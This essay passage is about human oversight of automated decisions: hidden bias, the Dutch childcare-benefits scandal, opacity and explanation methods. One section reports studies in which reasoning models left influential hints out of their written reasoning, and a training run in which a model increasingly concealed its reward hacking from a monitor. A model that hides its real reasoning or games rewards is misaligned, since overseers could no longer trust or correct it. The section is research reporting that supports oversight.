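The study also compares the doctors' choices with two alternatives. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference chance could easily produce. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but their figures are also compatible with no correction. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules,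 so the doctors may not be wholly to blame.

### What one officer can see

A doctor in that programme could see that a patient was very ill. But noticing the bias also required knowing that White patients with the same score were healthier on average, which no single patient's file shows. This kind of bias is visible only across many decisions, and an operator usually sees one at a time.

A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a system recommends refusing 10% of benefit applications from a large group and 15% from a smaller one, although both groups are equally entitled. The usual formula for the number of cases n needed from each group to detect the difference is

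n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates, 0.10 and 0.15. The value z₁ = 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The first factor is 2.80² = 7.84, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175, and the divisor is 0.05² = 0.0025. Each group therefore needs about 680 cases.

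An officer who sees two applications a day from the smaller group needs about 340 working days, or roughly a year and a half, to collect them. That assumes the officer keeps a tally and already knows which groups to compare. An officer who tries ten unrelated comparisons, by age, sex, district and so on, has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if the system is fair.

Larger gaps are much easier to find. If the system refused 30% of the smaller group, about 60 cases from each group would be enough, which the officer could collect in six weeks. Detecting a gap between refusal rates of 10% and 12% takes about 3,800 cases per group, or more than seven years of work. An organisation that combines the records of several hundred officers can collect that many cases in days, so monitoring outcomes across all decisions, one of the designs discussed later, can reveal gaps too small for individual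 officers to detect.

Even an officer who detected the gap would not know which refusals to reverse. A fair system might also have refused 10 of every 15 applicants refused in the smaller group, and the other five files might not look unusual.

OXREC shows how long a systematic error can last under these conditions. When the probation service introduced the program in 2018, the software swapped the formulas for people in prison and people outside it. It also had two other errors, including a wrong weight for drug problems. Staff used the program in every case on which they advised, but the errors remained until the inspectorate examined the code in 2025. The inspectorate estimated that the faults in the software and method put about 21% of general reoffending scores in the wrong risk category, usually one that was too low. It simulated every possible combination of answers, so the share among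 real clients may differ.

These were mostly programming errors rather than biased data, but the staff were in the same position as the benefits officer. If the program gives somebody a 34% risk when the correct figure is 39%, nothing that person later does can prove the score wrong. Staff could overrule OXREC if they gave reasons, but they were told in an internal podcast that their judgement without it was no better than tossing a coin.

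### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

In 2013, the Dutch tax authorities, which also pay childcare benefits, began using a "risk classification model" to find incorrect applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) uses government documents and a 2020 investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority to reconstruct how the model worked. The developers had compared past applications that the authorities classed as correct with those classed as incorrect. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its risk score.

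The model added up points for several dozen risk factors. One was not being a Dutch citizen, which raised an applicant's score. The system approved low-risk applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to an official for manual review. The official could label the applicant a fraudster but received no explanation for the high score.

When a family was selected, the authorities immediately stopped its payments. A missing signature or a late contribution to the childcare costs was enough for them to reclaim all the benefits they had paid, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros. If a parent labelled as a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authorities assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward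 as victims.

The Data Protection Authority found that officials had also used nationality outside the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that the injustice to the victims was unprecedented. The cabinet admitted that the tax authorities had been more likely to investigate people with a foreign or second nationality, and it resigned in January 2021.

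The government has disputed one point, telling Amnesty International that considering citizenship does not make nationality a risk factor. This is hard to accept, because the model gave some people higher scores for not being Dutch, even if it did not distinguish between foreign nationalities.

It is much less clear how many false accusations the model caused. Amnesty International itself attributes the scandal to a combination of harsh rules, rigid interpretation, obstruction and discrimination, with the model as one part. The model influenced whom the authorities investigated, while the rules determined how severely they punished small mistakes. Officials also worked for an organisation that had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection. Even a reviewer who understood the score perfectly would have had reasons to accept it. Still, manual review of every selected application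 failed to protect tens of thousands of people.

### A British audit

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a similar arrangement for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main welfare benefit. A trained model flags requests that may be fraudulent, and an employee decides whether to pay. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) examined its decisions from April 2024 to March 2025, when the department made 1.4 million advances.

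The audit compared how often the model flagged each group's requests with how often employees refused the flagged requests. It counted a flag as correct if an employee refused the request. The model flagged some age groups more often than people aged 35 to 44, but employees refused a smaller share of those groups' flagged requests. It also flagged foreign nationals more often than British nationals, but employees refused about the same share of flagged requests from both.

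The result for age is the clearer sign of a fault, because the model seems to have flagged some age groups on weaker grounds. The equal refusal rates for both nationalities are consistent with the model applying the same standard to each. Even so, a larger share of honest foreign applicants had to wait for a review, although flagged requests that employees approved took only one day longer at the median.

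The department found "minimal concerns of discrimination" but promised to retrain the model. Nationality does not seem to be one of the model's inputs. IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, received assurances of this after seeing classified information. The makers of the US health algorithm also removed race from its inputs, but removing a sensitive characteristic does not prevent unequal results, because other inputs can carry much the same information.

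An employee could not have discovered any of this, because the department does not tell employees which requests came from the model and mixes in randomly chosen ones. This is a sensible precaution against automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, but it means that auditors have to look for the patterns.

Age was the only legally protected characteristic the auditors could test, because too few of the flagged applicants had answered the department's equality questions. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that Amnesty International told a parliamentary committee that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". A tool that looks for unequal treatment without demographic data may be a partial remedy. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested one in *Auditing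 a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. On records of more than 250,000 Dutch students, it detected a known disparity affecting those with a non-European migration background.

The audit's result also depends on how a correct flag is defined. If employees are stricter with one group, they will refuse more of its requests, and the model will appear right about that group.

### How a system's decisions confirm its errors

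This problem grows when developers use review results to train the next version. Suppose two groups, A and B, each submit 1,000 applications, and 10% of each group's applications contain errors. Because of biased old records, the system sends 300 applications from A to reviewers and only 100 from B. If the system cannot tell which applications within a group contain errors, the reviewers find 30 errors in A and 10 in B.

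The system approves the remaining applications automatically, so nobody records their errors. In the new training data, A has three times as many recorded errors as B. If the next version divides 400 reviews in proportion to recorded errors, it again selects 300 applications from A and 100 from B, and reviewers again find 30 errors in A and 10 in B. The bias can continue indefinitely, even though every recorded error is real. If the new version shifts even more of its reviews to A, the gap in recorded errors widens.

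This is called a feedback loop. Following the system produces evidence in its favour, whereas in the pneumonia case, deaths among asthmatic patients would eventually have contradicted the rule.

The Dutch model could create a feedback loop because it learned from earlier classifications, changed with experience, and decided which applications officials would look at. The strict rules made this worse, because an official who looked hard enough at almost any family's file might find a missing signature or a late payment. In Britain, UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the Department for Work and Pensions trained its model on historical claimant data and fraud referrals. These facts do not show how strong the loop was in practice.

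In the example, dividing the errors found by the number of reviews would expose the mistake, because the rate is 10% in both groups. Real systems also select cases within groups, so this correction may not work for them. A better check is to review a random sample of all applications, including those with low scores, and use only that sample to estimate how common errors are. The British department's random referrals could serve this purpose if the department uses them in training.

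### Biased systems and biased people

People also make biased decisions, sometimes worse ones, and much of the bias in training data comes from them. The Dutch officials investigated every Ghanaian applicant without using a model. The probation service adopted its risk tools partly to counter unconscious bias among its own staff. If an organisation abandons a biased system and returns to unaided human judgement, the people affected may be no better off.

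The objection is right that a system's bias alone does not settle whether to use it. But a person who supervises the system may not correct that bias. Even a fair-minded officer in the sample-size example cannot see the pattern, and may add further bias. Later sections describe experiments on how people respond to biased advice.

To find out whether people or a system make better decisions in a particular setting, an organisation could have both separately decide the same random sample of applications. Another group of staff would decide them with the system's advice, as they would in normal use. Investigators who did not know any of these decisions would then establish the truth about each application. The organisation could then compare the wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals that each of the three methods produced in each group of applicants.

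The existing studies only partly compare algorithms with people working without them. The US health study compared doctors who saw the algorithm's selections with several simulated rules, but not with doctors working without an algorithm. DWP found its model about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk, but this does not show how the model compares with experienced staff choosing for themselves.

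The organisation also has to choose its measure of fairness in advance. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes a dispute over COMPAS, a US program that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend. ProPublica journalists showed that, among people who did not reoffend, error rates differed by race. The manufacturer replied that a given score meant the same risk of reoffending whatever the person's race. Both claims can be true, and when the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program generally cannot meet both standards. Neither standard helps if the police record one group's offences more thoroughly than another's.

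If a system and the staff are equally biased, the system repeats one error across every case it handles, while different officials may err in different directions. The system's bias may also be easier to correct. The makers of the health algorithm removed most of the measured gap by changing one label, whereas an employer would have to change the habits of each official.

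## Opacity: what the operator cannot see, and what explanations add

The researchers who uncovered the asthma rule and the biased cost label had data and time that operators rarely have.

Automation is opaque when an operator cannot find out, in the time available, what its solution depends on. Opacity therefore depends on who is asking and how long they have. The advice to slow C may be opaque to a controller with a few minutes to act but clear to an engineer who can spend a week with the training records.

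### Sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: secrecy by companies or governments, people's lack of technical knowledge, and the nature and scale of machine learning. The British welfare department practises a mild form of secrecy by not telling its own staff which requests its model flagged. Most Dutch probation officers would have lacked the technical knowledge to spot the swapped formulas in OXREC, even with the code in front of them.

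Disclosure and training do little to reduce the opacity that comes from scale. A large neural network computes its answer from millions or billions of numbers, and a reader cannot look up the one that stands for "hour of day". Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, note that developers may retrain a system every few weeks or months, so a full review is out of date before anyone finishes it. They call a system opaque in practice if people could understand it but lack the skill or time, and opaque in principle if nobody can understand it, including its developers. They consider virtually all systems trained on large datasets opaque in both senses.

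DeGrave and colleagues established that their X-ray model relied on the markers for left and right without understanding every calculation in it. An operator also needs to know only what the model relies on, but has to find out much faster.

Opacity also differs from complexity. OXREC uses just 13 characteristics, but its errors went unnoticed for seven years. Nobody can follow every step of a computer weather forecast, yet a forecaster can often see that a storm warning depends on an area of low pressure to the west.

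An opaque system can still be predictable. A controller might soon learn that the system in the timetable example sends aircraft south every afternoon, and still believe that it was reading the status of the military area. Conversely, an employee at the British department who learned that a request came from the randomly chosen group would know exactly why it had arrived, but could not have predicted it.

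### What an operator may want to know

An operator who complains that they don't understand a system may want to know why it produced this solution, when it tends to fail, or what it will do next. Answering one of these questions may not help with the others. If a controller knows that 40% of the advisories for C's route since last month have been wrong, they have a good reason to refuse the next one, even if nobody can say what causes the errors. To predict the system's next move, the controller needs experience of consistent behaviour or a display of the system's planned actions, neither of which has to include a reason.

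Users do not always ask for reasons. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows a team building an AI system for clinicians. The team expected to need a standard explanation method but settled on a graph that shows a prediction for each five-second window. The clinicians consistently used the graph and took its predictions into account even when they disagreed with them. But the team was looking for a format that clinicians would trust, and such a format may not help them notice a wrong prediction.

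### How a feature attribution is made

Most research on explanations addresses why a system produced a particular solution. A feature attribution explains this by giving each input a number for its contribution.

Take the bad version of the advice about C. Suppose the system gives "slow C" a score from 0 to 100 and shows the advisory if the score is at least 50. To keep the example small, the score depends on only two features:

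| | C on its usual route | C on another route |
|---|---|---|
| Busy arrival hours | 90 | 30 |
| Other hours | 20 | 10 |

The actual case is at the top left, with a score of 90. To divide the credit, the method needs a baseline for comparison, here the case at the bottom right, with a score of 10. It then switches the features from their baseline values to their actual ones and records how the score changes. If it switches the hour first, the hour adds 20 points and the route then adds 60. If it switches the route first, the route adds 10 and the hour adds 70. The method averages over both orders:

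hour: (20 + 70) / 2 = 45  
route: (60 + 10) / 2 = 35

Together these averages make up the 80 points between the baseline and the actual score. They are called Shapley values, after a method in game theory for dividing a joint profit. Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so the popular method SHAP usually estimates the averages. LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records the system's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs. For an image, the features are pixels or patches, and the result is usually a heatmap laid over the picture.

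The controller would see "busy hours 45, route 35". These numbers are correct, but they do not show that neither feature alone would have triggered the advisory. They also depend on the baseline. If the engineers had chosen a baseline case in busy hours on another route, the hour would have received 0 points and the route 60. Most importantly, the numbers do not show whether the features are good reasons to slow a flight. Busy hours sound like a sensible one, and the withdrawn procedure cannot appear in the explanation because it was never an input.

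An attribution may also look the same for a right and a wrong solution. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns that the features contributing most to correct predictions may overlap with those behind incorrect ones. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), experts examined LIME explanations that ranked each patient's attributes by their influence on a heart-attack prediction. One of the predictions was a false alarm that the model made with 97% confidence.

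### How a counterfactual explanation is made

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the case that would have changed the solution. The method alters one or more features of the actual case, runs the system again, and searches for the smallest change that produces a different solution.

In the example, moving the case outside the busy hours lowers the score from 90 to 20, so the advisory disappears. The explanation would be "Outside the busy arrival hours, the system would not have advised slowing C." This is a better clue than the attribution because A and B are converging whatever the time, so a controller may well wonder why the time of day matters. In the good version of the example, the explanation might be that the system would not have advised slowing C if the crew of A had not asked to climb. That would show the controller the purpose of the plan.

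But the method could equally have changed the route instead, since putting C on another route lowers the score to 30. A controller who saw only that explanation would have less reason to be suspicious. With hundreds of features, many small changes may work, and some describe situations that could never occur. A counterfactual also doesn't explain why a feature affects the score, so the controller still has to work out that the hour is standing in for an old procedure.

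*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes how counterfactual explanations work for images: the computer has to generate an altered picture, which people compare with the original. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 118 people received counterfactual images, LIME explanations or another kind of heatmap. The counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, and more trust is a benefit only if the system is trustworthy.

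### Looking for a flaw that nobody suspects

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut to someone who does not know what to look for. The researchers planted the shortcuts themselves. In a dataset of hand X-rays used to train models to estimate children's bone age, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every image from before puberty. In other versions, they added a striped pattern or blurred the background. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

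To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to images it had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as flawed if more than 85% of its answers switched to the class associated with the tag, and as sound if fewer than 10% did so for any of the planted signals. They then applied three types of explanation: heatmaps, a method that measures how much an answer depends on a concept the user chooses, and a ranking of the training examples that most influenced an answer.

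On hand X-rays with the tag, the flawed model's heatmaps were fairly close to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 means identical. So an engineer who already suspects the tag can confirm the suspicion by checking an image that contains it. On an image without the tag, the heatmap cannot highlight it. Most of the flawed model's heatmaps for such images differed from those of a sound model, but an engineer with only one model cannot make that comparison.

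The heatmaps also raised false alarms. When the researchers showed tagged hand X-rays to a model that did not rely on the tag, its heatmaps still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the map that highlighted only the tag. None of the heatmap methods reliably exposed the blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge a model that recognises dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

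| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw an explanation rated the flawed model a point lower than people who saw only its predictions, but their rating of 3 was still the middle of the scale. Only people who had both the warning and the concept method clearly rejected the model, and that method works only if somebody has thought of the right concept to test.

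Other researchers are more optimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way of comparing explanation methods and argues that some may detect unknown spurious correlations. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to recordings of emotional speech so that a model would learn to rely on them. The explanations located the coughs well, with an AUC of 0.92, and the researchers argue that this would have exposed the problem to somebody unaware of it. In the recording they show, however, the explanation for a model trained on clean data also gave the cough some weight, because, they think, the cough affected that model slightly. Somebody who did not know which model had been trained on the added coughs would have had to decide how much weight indicated a problem.

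Explanations seem to work better when people combine many of them. Bolaños and colleagues cut out the stretches of sound that best explained a classifier's decisions, had AI models describe each one in words, and used a language model to find what recurred. For the applause classifier, "laughter" kept appearing, which a person could recognise as a mistake. Features with plain names also help. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from hundreds of records, and a closer look showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor. Developers can find such patterns before the system goes into use, which is harder for a doctor at a bedside who sees one explanation for one patient.

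### Clinicians and the biased X-ray model

Even an explanation that exposes a flaw may not help. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in 2023, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure, each including a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

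Each participant diagnosed two patients without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model that the researchers deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. About half of the participants also received heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. The heatmaps for the age-biased model highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs.

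| | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Without AI, the participants were right 73% of the time. The biased model lowered their accuracy far more than the standard model raised it, and the heatmaps recovered only about two percentage points of the loss. That improvement could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps may still have had some effect, but they are unlikely to have undone most of the harm.

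This result is more troubling than Adebayo's, because a heatmap on the bones is about as clear a sign as one could hope for. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the heatmap and what it implies about the model. They would also have needed to reach their own diagnosis after dismissing the model's. Clinicians might take more care with real patients than with written cases, but they would also have less time on a busy ward.

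Later experiments have mostly had similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI system that combined several kinds of data. Explanations in ordinary language raised the share who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, 40.0% overrode it without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall performance improved, but the researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

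Explanations sometimes make people more likely to accept incorrect advice. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) found that participants agreed with the AI's incorrect recommendations 77% of the time without an explanation and 92% of the time when they saw which features mattered. Each group of five patients contained only one incorrect recommendation, so the finding rests on few cases. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) suggests a possible reason. Eye tracking showed that users who received explanations spent more time looking at them and less time looking at the shift plan. They accepted about as much advice as before, but they seem to have read the explanation instead of checking the plan.

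There is some contrary evidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study in which explanations improved clinicians' performance, measured by both agreement with correct advice and rejection of incorrect advice. But such a combined score can rise even if people only agree with more of the correct advice, as happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. The fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026) is more encouraging. Participants decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research, and they could read the evidence documents themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report on the same experiment, found that some people compared the explanation with the evidence and noticed errors in the system's logic. They could do this because they had the evidence, whereas a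 controller who reads "busy hours 45" has nothing comparable to check it against.

### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This kind of explanation appeals to operators because it is in plain language and requires no knowledge of baselines or heatmaps, but it would be reliable only if it included the considerations that determined the answer.

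In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint.

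Both models are from early 2025, and current models may have quite different rates. The method is still sound because it tests the effect of changing one thing in the question, much like swapping the markers on the chest X-rays.

Training can also make the written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning in one training run. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task properly, for example by exploiting a gap in a test. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training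 to 36.4% by the end.

This was a small run that did not produce a production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An operator has no way of knowing whether another developer also avoids such penalties.

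Most of the hacks still appeared in the reasoning, however, so reading it is worthwhile. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring written reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warns that this will miss some cases and that changes in how developers build models could make it less useful. One such change may have begun. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra uses a technique that lets it work outside the step-by-step thinking of most reasoning models, which would leave less of its reasoning in the text for a reader to check.

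Written reasoning is therefore more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. The controller could reject the advice about C at once if the reasoning behind it mentioned last month's procedure, but would learn little about whether the advice was sound from a tidy argument about traffic flow.

### Does anybody need to understand the system?

The case for adding explanations to opaque systems assumes that people should rely on a system for serious decisions only if someone responsible understands what its solutions depend on, and that explanations can provide this understanding. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* defends both premises, arguing that explanations let doctors assess a result critically and adapt it to the patient instead of having to trust it.

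The philosopher Alex John London denies the first premise. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. Many plausible medical theories have also led to useless or harmful treatments. In his view, careful testing that shows a treatment works is enough to justify it, and the same should go for a diagnostic system.

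The comparison with drugs is a good one, but an AI system needs more than a single test. A shortcut it has learned can fail overnight when a hospital changes its procedures, while the chemistry of aspirin stays the same. The system in the timetable example had a proven accuracy of 95% until the air force changed its hours. The health-cost algorithm was also accurate, but only in predicting costs. Testing is enough only if it measures the right outcome in the place where people use the system, and if somebody keeps repeating it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* draws a similar parallel with the monitoring of drugs after approval, and argues that clinicians should help evaluate AI models for as long as the models are in use.

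London's position also leaves the operator with little part in keeping the system safe. A proven accuracy of 95% gives a controller reason to follow the system in general, but does not help them recognise the 5% of solutions that are wrong. If accuracy is the only safeguard, safety depends on the people who test and monitor the system, and the controller's approval of each advisory adds little.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the original model, and nobody would need the original. For high-stakes decisions, she wants developers to use models that people can read directly, and says these are often just as accurate when the data has meaningful features.

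The pneumonia case supports Rudin, because Caruana and colleagues found the chest-pain pattern by reading their newer model. But a readable model helps only if somebody checks it, and nobody checked OXREC's formulas for years. Rudin's claim about accuracy is also harder to defend for X-rays and other images, where individual pixels mean nothing on their own. Some authors therefore make the requirement for interpretability depend on the stakes. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* cites a review arguing that opaque but accurate systems are tolerable for low-risk screening, but that high-risk treatment requires interpretable reasons.

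Wood and Rebera reject the first premise in a different way from London. They argue that a skilled operator can use an opaque system responsibly by getting to know it as an animal handler gets to know an animal. Such an operator learns what the system does well and which signs suggest that it is near its limits. They write mainly about the military. In one of their examples, a system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a guard watches the video and sees that there is no weapon.

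The guard succeeds because the video shows the right answer, and checking it requires no knowledge of the system. The advice about C cannot be checked this way. To get to know a system, operators must also learn afterwards which of its solutions were wrong, and the benefits officer and the probation officer seldom find out.

By default, Wood and Rebera would not use an opaque system, and they think people who lack a minimal understanding of one should not use it. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. A commander facing attacks on several fronts should consider handing some tasks to an opaque system if she would otherwise run out of the judgement she needs for the rest. But an overloaded commander is also less able to notice when the system goes wrong. They suggest restricting where and for how long such a system may operate, which she can do only if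 she knows roughly what mistakes it might make.

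## Solutions the operator would never have considered

A controller who cannot find out what an advisory depends on can still compare it with their own plan and accept it if the two match. This check takes a second or two and requires no knowledge of the system, but it doesn't help with the advice to slow C, because the controller has no plan that involves C.

A solution is unfamiliar if the operator did not consider it and would not have produced it unaided. This depends on the operator as well as the solution. An instructor may recognise a plan that puzzles a trainee, and a controller who has watched the system slow distant aircraft twenty times will start to think of such plans too. Conformance is how closely a system's solution matches the one the operator would have chosen. An unfamiliar solution has low conformance, but so does a familiar one that the operator considered and rejected.

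Neither term implies anything about quality. The table shows what happens to good and bad solutions if an operator relies on comparison alone.

| | Good solution | Bad solution |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The operator accepts it and saves some time | The operator accepts it, having been about to make the same mistake |
| Unfamiliar | The operator refuses it and loses the benefit | The operator refuses it and avoids the harm |

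Comparing the system's solution with the operator's own gives the right answer in two of the four cases. It works well when the operator is skilled and the system is poor, because most of the system's unexpected solutions are then bad. As the system improves, more of its unexpected solutions are good, and operators who rely on comparison reject more good solutions.

This puts designers in a dilemma. A system that only repeats what controllers already do can save them time, but it will not find better solutions. It might find them by departing from controllers' habits, but controllers would then lose their quickest way to check its solutions just when those solutions could help most. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues showed computer-generated plans to 21 people, about half of them experienced controllers and half students. Most saw no use for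 the plans when only two aircraft were in conflict, but thought they could help with three or more, when they were least likely to have a ready plan of their own.

### Move 37 and the power of veto

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* recounts that its 37th move in the second game made a commentator check his screens for a mistake. AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose that move. The move proved critical to winning the game.

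According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo started with thousands of expert games and then played against versions of itself, learning from its mistakes. Without the self-play, it would have had little reason to prefer a move that experts almost never make.

Suppose DeepMind had appointed a strong professional to supervise AlphaGo, with the power to veto any move and play another. At move 37, comparing the move with their own plan would have led the supervisor to veto it. The one-in-ten-thousand figure would not have justified the veto, because it measures how rarely people would choose the move, not how likely the move is to be bad. But the supervisor could not have assumed that AlphaGo's strange moves were always brilliant either. AlphaGo lost the fourth game, and even after the fifth was over, Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) left open whether an early move that looked like a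 mistake had been creative and effective.

The program's record was better evidence, since AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in all five of their games and Lee in the first. A supervisor who vetoed every move they would not have played would have reduced the program to roughly their own strength. The sensible policy was to allow a strange move unless the supervisor could find a reply that refuted it.

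That policy does not carry over to air traffic control, because the stakes are different. Let p be the probability that an unfamiliar solution is good, g the gain from accepting it if it is, and l the loss from accepting it if it is bad, both compared with the operator's ordinary alternative. Accepting is better on average if

pg > (1 − p)l, or p > l / (g + l).

In Go, accepting a bad move or vetoing a good one can at worst lose the game. If g and l are about equal, the supervisor should accept whenever p is above one half. With the advice about C, the possible loss is far greater than the possible gain. If l is 99 times g, the supervisor should accept only when p is above 99%.

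The system's overall record may also overstate p. Suppose it has given 900 familiar advisories, 20 of them wrong, and 100 unfamiliar ones, 30 of them wrong. It is then right 95% of the time overall but only 70% of the time when its advice is unfamiliar. A shortcut can easily produce this pattern, because a rule that has stopped making sense tends to give advice that looks strange. To decide whether to follow unfamiliar advice, the controller needs the system's record on that kind of advice, which few organisations are likely to keep.

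### Judging a solution and producing one

People can often judge solutions they could never have produced. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to many optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that can check every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, however strange the construction. Writing about another OpenAI proof, on the equations of fluid flow, Scientific American said that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but that is far less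 work than finding the proof.

People can also build on a solution that none of them had thought of. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. According to OpenAI, mathematicians commonly believed for decades that no arrangement could do much better than a rescaled grid. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

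A controller can check parts of a traffic plan almost as mechanically. The advice about C is hard to judge partly because it contains only the first step. If it came as a complete plan ("slow C by 30 knots, then climb A to 36,000 feet"), a computer could project all three flight paths and check whether the aircraft stay far enough apart. In the version of the story where the advice is bad, the projection would show A and B still converging at 35,000 feet.

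Such a check can be useful without being perfect. Suppose 90% of a system's unfamiliar plans are good, and a check passes all of those while catching 95% of the bad ones. Of every 1,000 plans, 900 good ones and 5 bad ones pass. The controller can be 99.4% sure that a plan that passes is good, which is above the threshold in the earlier example. But this figure holds only if the check's errors are independent of the system's. If both are built on the assumption that B will descend early, the check will pass the bad plan every time.

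Controllers can judge other merits of a traffic plan only as it unfolds. The crew of A may be slow to climb, the wind may differ from the forecast, or C may reach the next controller at an awkward moment. A controller who waits to see how a plan turns out loses the chance to choose another, whereas a mathematician can examine a finished proof for a month without losing anything.

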